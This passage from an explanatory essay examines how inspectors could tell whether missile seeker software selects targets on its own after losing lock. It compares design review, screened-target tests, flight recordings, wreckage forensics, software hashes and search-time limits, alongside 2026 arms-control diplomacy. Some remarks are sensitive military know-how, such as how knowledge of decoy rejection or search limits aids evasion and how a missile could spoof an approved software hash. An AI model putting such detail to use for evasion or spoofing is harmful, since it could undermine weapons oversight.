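One can argue that this weapon is still human-selected because the operator made the only choice of target and the software was carrying it out. Its designers intended it to return to the marked truck. If it hits the middle truck instead, that is an "unintended engagement" under the directive, and occasional failures don't change a weapon's class. A Maverick that follows a fire, for example, is still semi-autonomous. The missile will also land somewhere whether or not it searches, and in a town, searching for the right truck may do less harm than not searching.

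The opposing argument is that once the lock breaks, the operator's mark has no further effect unless the software has kept something unique to that truck. A search for "a truck" picks one member of a class. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that a weapon that does this falls within the definition. Just Security makes a similar point about the scattered tank formation, saying that letting a swarm hunt for the separate tanks would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original order.

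Each side is right about some seekers. The best way to tell a tracker from a target selector is to check what the software does when it can't distinguish between the trucks. In the earlier example, the middle truck outscored the front one by only 0.01. Software that takes the highest score attacks the middle truck, while software that needs a lead of 0.05 gives up and the missile misses.

Requiring the best match to beat the second-best by a set margin isn't enough, though. If the marked truck has turned off the road and only one other truck is in view, there is no second match to compare, and the missile attacks the wrong truck. The software also needs evidence tied to the marked truck, such as its predicted position. Whatever its makers call the feature, a seeker is selecting a target if it attacks the best available truck without such evidence, and is still a tracker if it breaks off instead.

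The directive supports the same conclusion, because it requires a missile that can't get more input from the operator to end an attack it can't finish as intended.

### The same missile with different software

The camera, processor and airframe can be identical in both kinds of missile. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that full autonomy may be only a setting on a weapon that a person otherwise controls. Even the operator may see no difference when the missile is locked before launch. In both cases the gunner frames a truck and the symbols confirm the lock. The two programs behave differently only after launch, if the target disappears. The directive requires displays to make clear which actions the system will perform, so an American gunner should at least learn of a search mode in training, though an observer watching over the gunner's shoulder would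 not learn of it.

Maverick shows that software can change what a missile does while its users notice nothing new in the cockpit. The manufacturer dealt with the AGM-65G's slow-growing track gate by changing the tracking software. Air & Space Forces Magazine also credits software with that model's ability to track larger targets. It reports tracker upgrades for the AGM-65H and AGM-65K too, but doesn't say whether those involved new hardware. None of these changes is known to have added recognition, but new tracking software in an existing missile could add it.

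A processor from the 1990s may be too slow to run a modern trained model, and Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That inference is probably too strong for missiles, because the original Brimstone searched radar images for vehicles long before such chips were common.

American rules require testers to look for new operating states after a software change, and a semi-autonomous weapon normally needs senior review if a modification makes it autonomous. But the Pentagon's own staff decide whether an update has made a weapon autonomous.

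### Reading the design

An outside inspector could start with the requirements, the code, the training labels and the state transition matrix, which shows how a system can pass from one operating state to another. In a seeker, the inspector would look for the step from "target lost" back to "tracking". The design is a tracker if that step requires a match with the marked truck's own image and predicted position, and a target selector if any truck is accepted.

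The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that the feasibility of a weapon's legal review depends partly on early choices by software suppliers, such as whether their data can be audited. Good records make inspection possible, but they can still misdescribe the missile. The AGM-65G's gate grew far more slowly than its specification required, so an inspector who checked only the documents would have passed the faulty model.

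A trained model is even harder to judge from its code, because what it classifies as a truck depends on millions of numbers set during training. Inspecting the code also exposes the most secrets, and someone who knows how a seeker rejects decoys can build better decoys.

### Taking the marked target away

Testing avoids some of these problems. Testers could lock a seeker onto one truck, hide that truck behind a screen during the approach and leave two similar trucks in view. If the seeker turns to one of the visible trucks, it can attack an object nobody marked. A classical tracker may do this too, so the result doesn't prove that the software recognises trucks, but it does show the behaviour the rules address.

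A seeker that switches trucks one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of completing ten trials without switching. Testers need 59 trials without a switch to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in twenty. Firing 59 Javelins at about $200,000 each would cost nearly $12 million. Captive flights, in which the missile is not launched, would be far cheaper.

Such a test covers only the trucks, weather and backgrounds that the testers chose, and the state could load different software afterwards. Foreign observers would also learn how long a screen has to hide a truck before the seeker loses it, which would help an enemy evade the missile.

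### Recordings and wreckage

A recording could establish what happened in a real attack if it included the operator's mark, the seeker's picture and every change of mode. Pictures are better evidence than status messages because a missile can register a normal track after losing its target, as Hammer 22 did.

A missile that explodes usually destroys any recorder inside it, and a fire-and-forget missile normally sends nothing back. Fitting a transmitter, as the Air Force does for tests, would solve this, but an enemy might detect or intercept the signal. The launcher can record the lock more easily, but that recording stops when the missile leaves. Military video also reveals the sensor's quality and the crew's position, and the side that holds the video can edit or withhold it.

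Kallenborn therefore relies more on weapons recovered after use. Investigators can sometimes extract flight logs, images and video from them, though encryption or a self-destruct device may prevent this. He also suggests checking whether the weapon reacted too fast for a person to have controlled it and whether it has any way to receive commands. Neither clue helps with a missile locked before launch, because even a classical tracker reacts 30 times a second and Javelin has never had a link to its gunner in flight.

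A strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, shows what wreckage can and can't prove. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station there. Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that people had directed the drone towards the station. Investigators found an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to pick out a target by visual recognition, probably propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drone apparently had no antenna, and that Ukrainian commanders concluded from this and the other hardware that it was fully autonomous.

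The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering at the end, which was also true of the first Walleye. The software is much better evidence, because it can help show whether anyone had marked the tanks. The public accounts don't include the code, and the findings come from one side in the war.

### Sealing the software

Inspectors could use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check that a missile still runs the software version that passed review. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about the program, so this check exposes the fewest secrets of all these checks.

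Comparing hashes also shows the least, because a match means only that the file is the same, not that it is harmless. A missile could be built to report the approved hash while running something else, so inspectors would need hardware they trust to read the memory. The seal would have to cover settings and target lists as well as code, since changing one number could widen a search from five metres to five hundred.

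Armed forces also want to change this software quickly. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data, partly so that engineers can correct faults. Every correction would break the seal and require another review, and software that keeps learning after deployment could not be sealed.

### Limiting the search after break-lock

A rule could instead limit what any missile may do once it has lost its target, whatever software it carries. Suppose three trucks drive at 30 kilometres an hour, 10 metres apart, and the tracker predicts where the front one should be. If a truck can gain or lose 2 metres per second of speed each second, its greatest distance from the predicted spot after $t$ seconds is

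$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 \times t^2 = t^2$$

in metres. After two seconds the missile has to search within 4 metres of the spot, which leaves out the other trucks. After just over three seconds the search area reaches the next truck in the column, and position alone can no longer tell them apart. A rule for this column might therefore allow three seconds of searching and then require the missile to disarm its warhead.

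Testers could check such a limit far more easily than a general claim that a missile "does not select targets". The limit would still fail if another truck drove into the search area, and a limit that is safe in open desert might be far too loose for a street. States would also hesitate to publish it, because an enemy who knew the figure would need only enough smoke to last four seconds.

### Who thinks the checks would work

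Outside inspection received little attention in the public diplomacy of 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the Geneva talks, records the first reactions to the revised draft on 3 September. None of the first ten delegations to speak, from Switzerland to France, raised verification. Armenia welcomed the draft's references to legal reviews, which states conduct on their own weapons. Turkey then said for the record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. This condition would rule out a full design review by foreigners, though perhaps not a witnessed test.

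The wider trend in arms control is also unfavourable. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Governments that no longer agree to have their missiles counted will probably be even slower to let inspectors examine the software inside them.

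Researchers have been pessimistic for years about verifying what a weapon's software can do, and somewhat less so about monitoring what states do. An earlier Lawfare article quotes a US government commission that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for technical ways to verify it. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018), from a group of researchers who favour a ban, describes the difficulty of proving that software has no autonomous option as a serious obstacle, but predicts that states would find large programmes hard to hide. Kallenborn thinks forensics could deter the worst violations, though not stop all of them, and wants governments and other organisations to pay for the research.

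Campaigners have focused on getting binding rules in the first place. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a protocol to be negotiated within a year. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which makes many of the guidance modules in question, among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one.

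### Judging the attack instead of the code

Another approach is to judge whether the commander used the missile responsibly, without inspecting the software. A commander who knows that a seeker may lock onto any truck could reasonably approve its use against a column alone in the desert and refuse it on a road with buses. This approach works for every software version and fits the American standard of "appropriate" human judgement.

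However, the commander has to know how the missile behaves, and someone has to be able to find out afterwards what the commander knew. Just Security considers it unclear whether the officer who approved an attack on a formation could be held responsible for what a swarm did after the tanks scattered. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva talks that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. On that view, an inquiry after the attack can't make up for using a missile whose behavior nobody could predict.

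Official assurances are hard to test without records. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes new American targeting doctrine that envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Secrecy can also stop an inquiry, as it helped to do in the lawsuit over the Marines killed near Khafji.

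For a missile locked on before launch, the most useful record may be the seeker's image at the moment of lock-on, which investigators could compare with what the missile hit. Javelin's Block 1 launch unit can already output this image through its video port.
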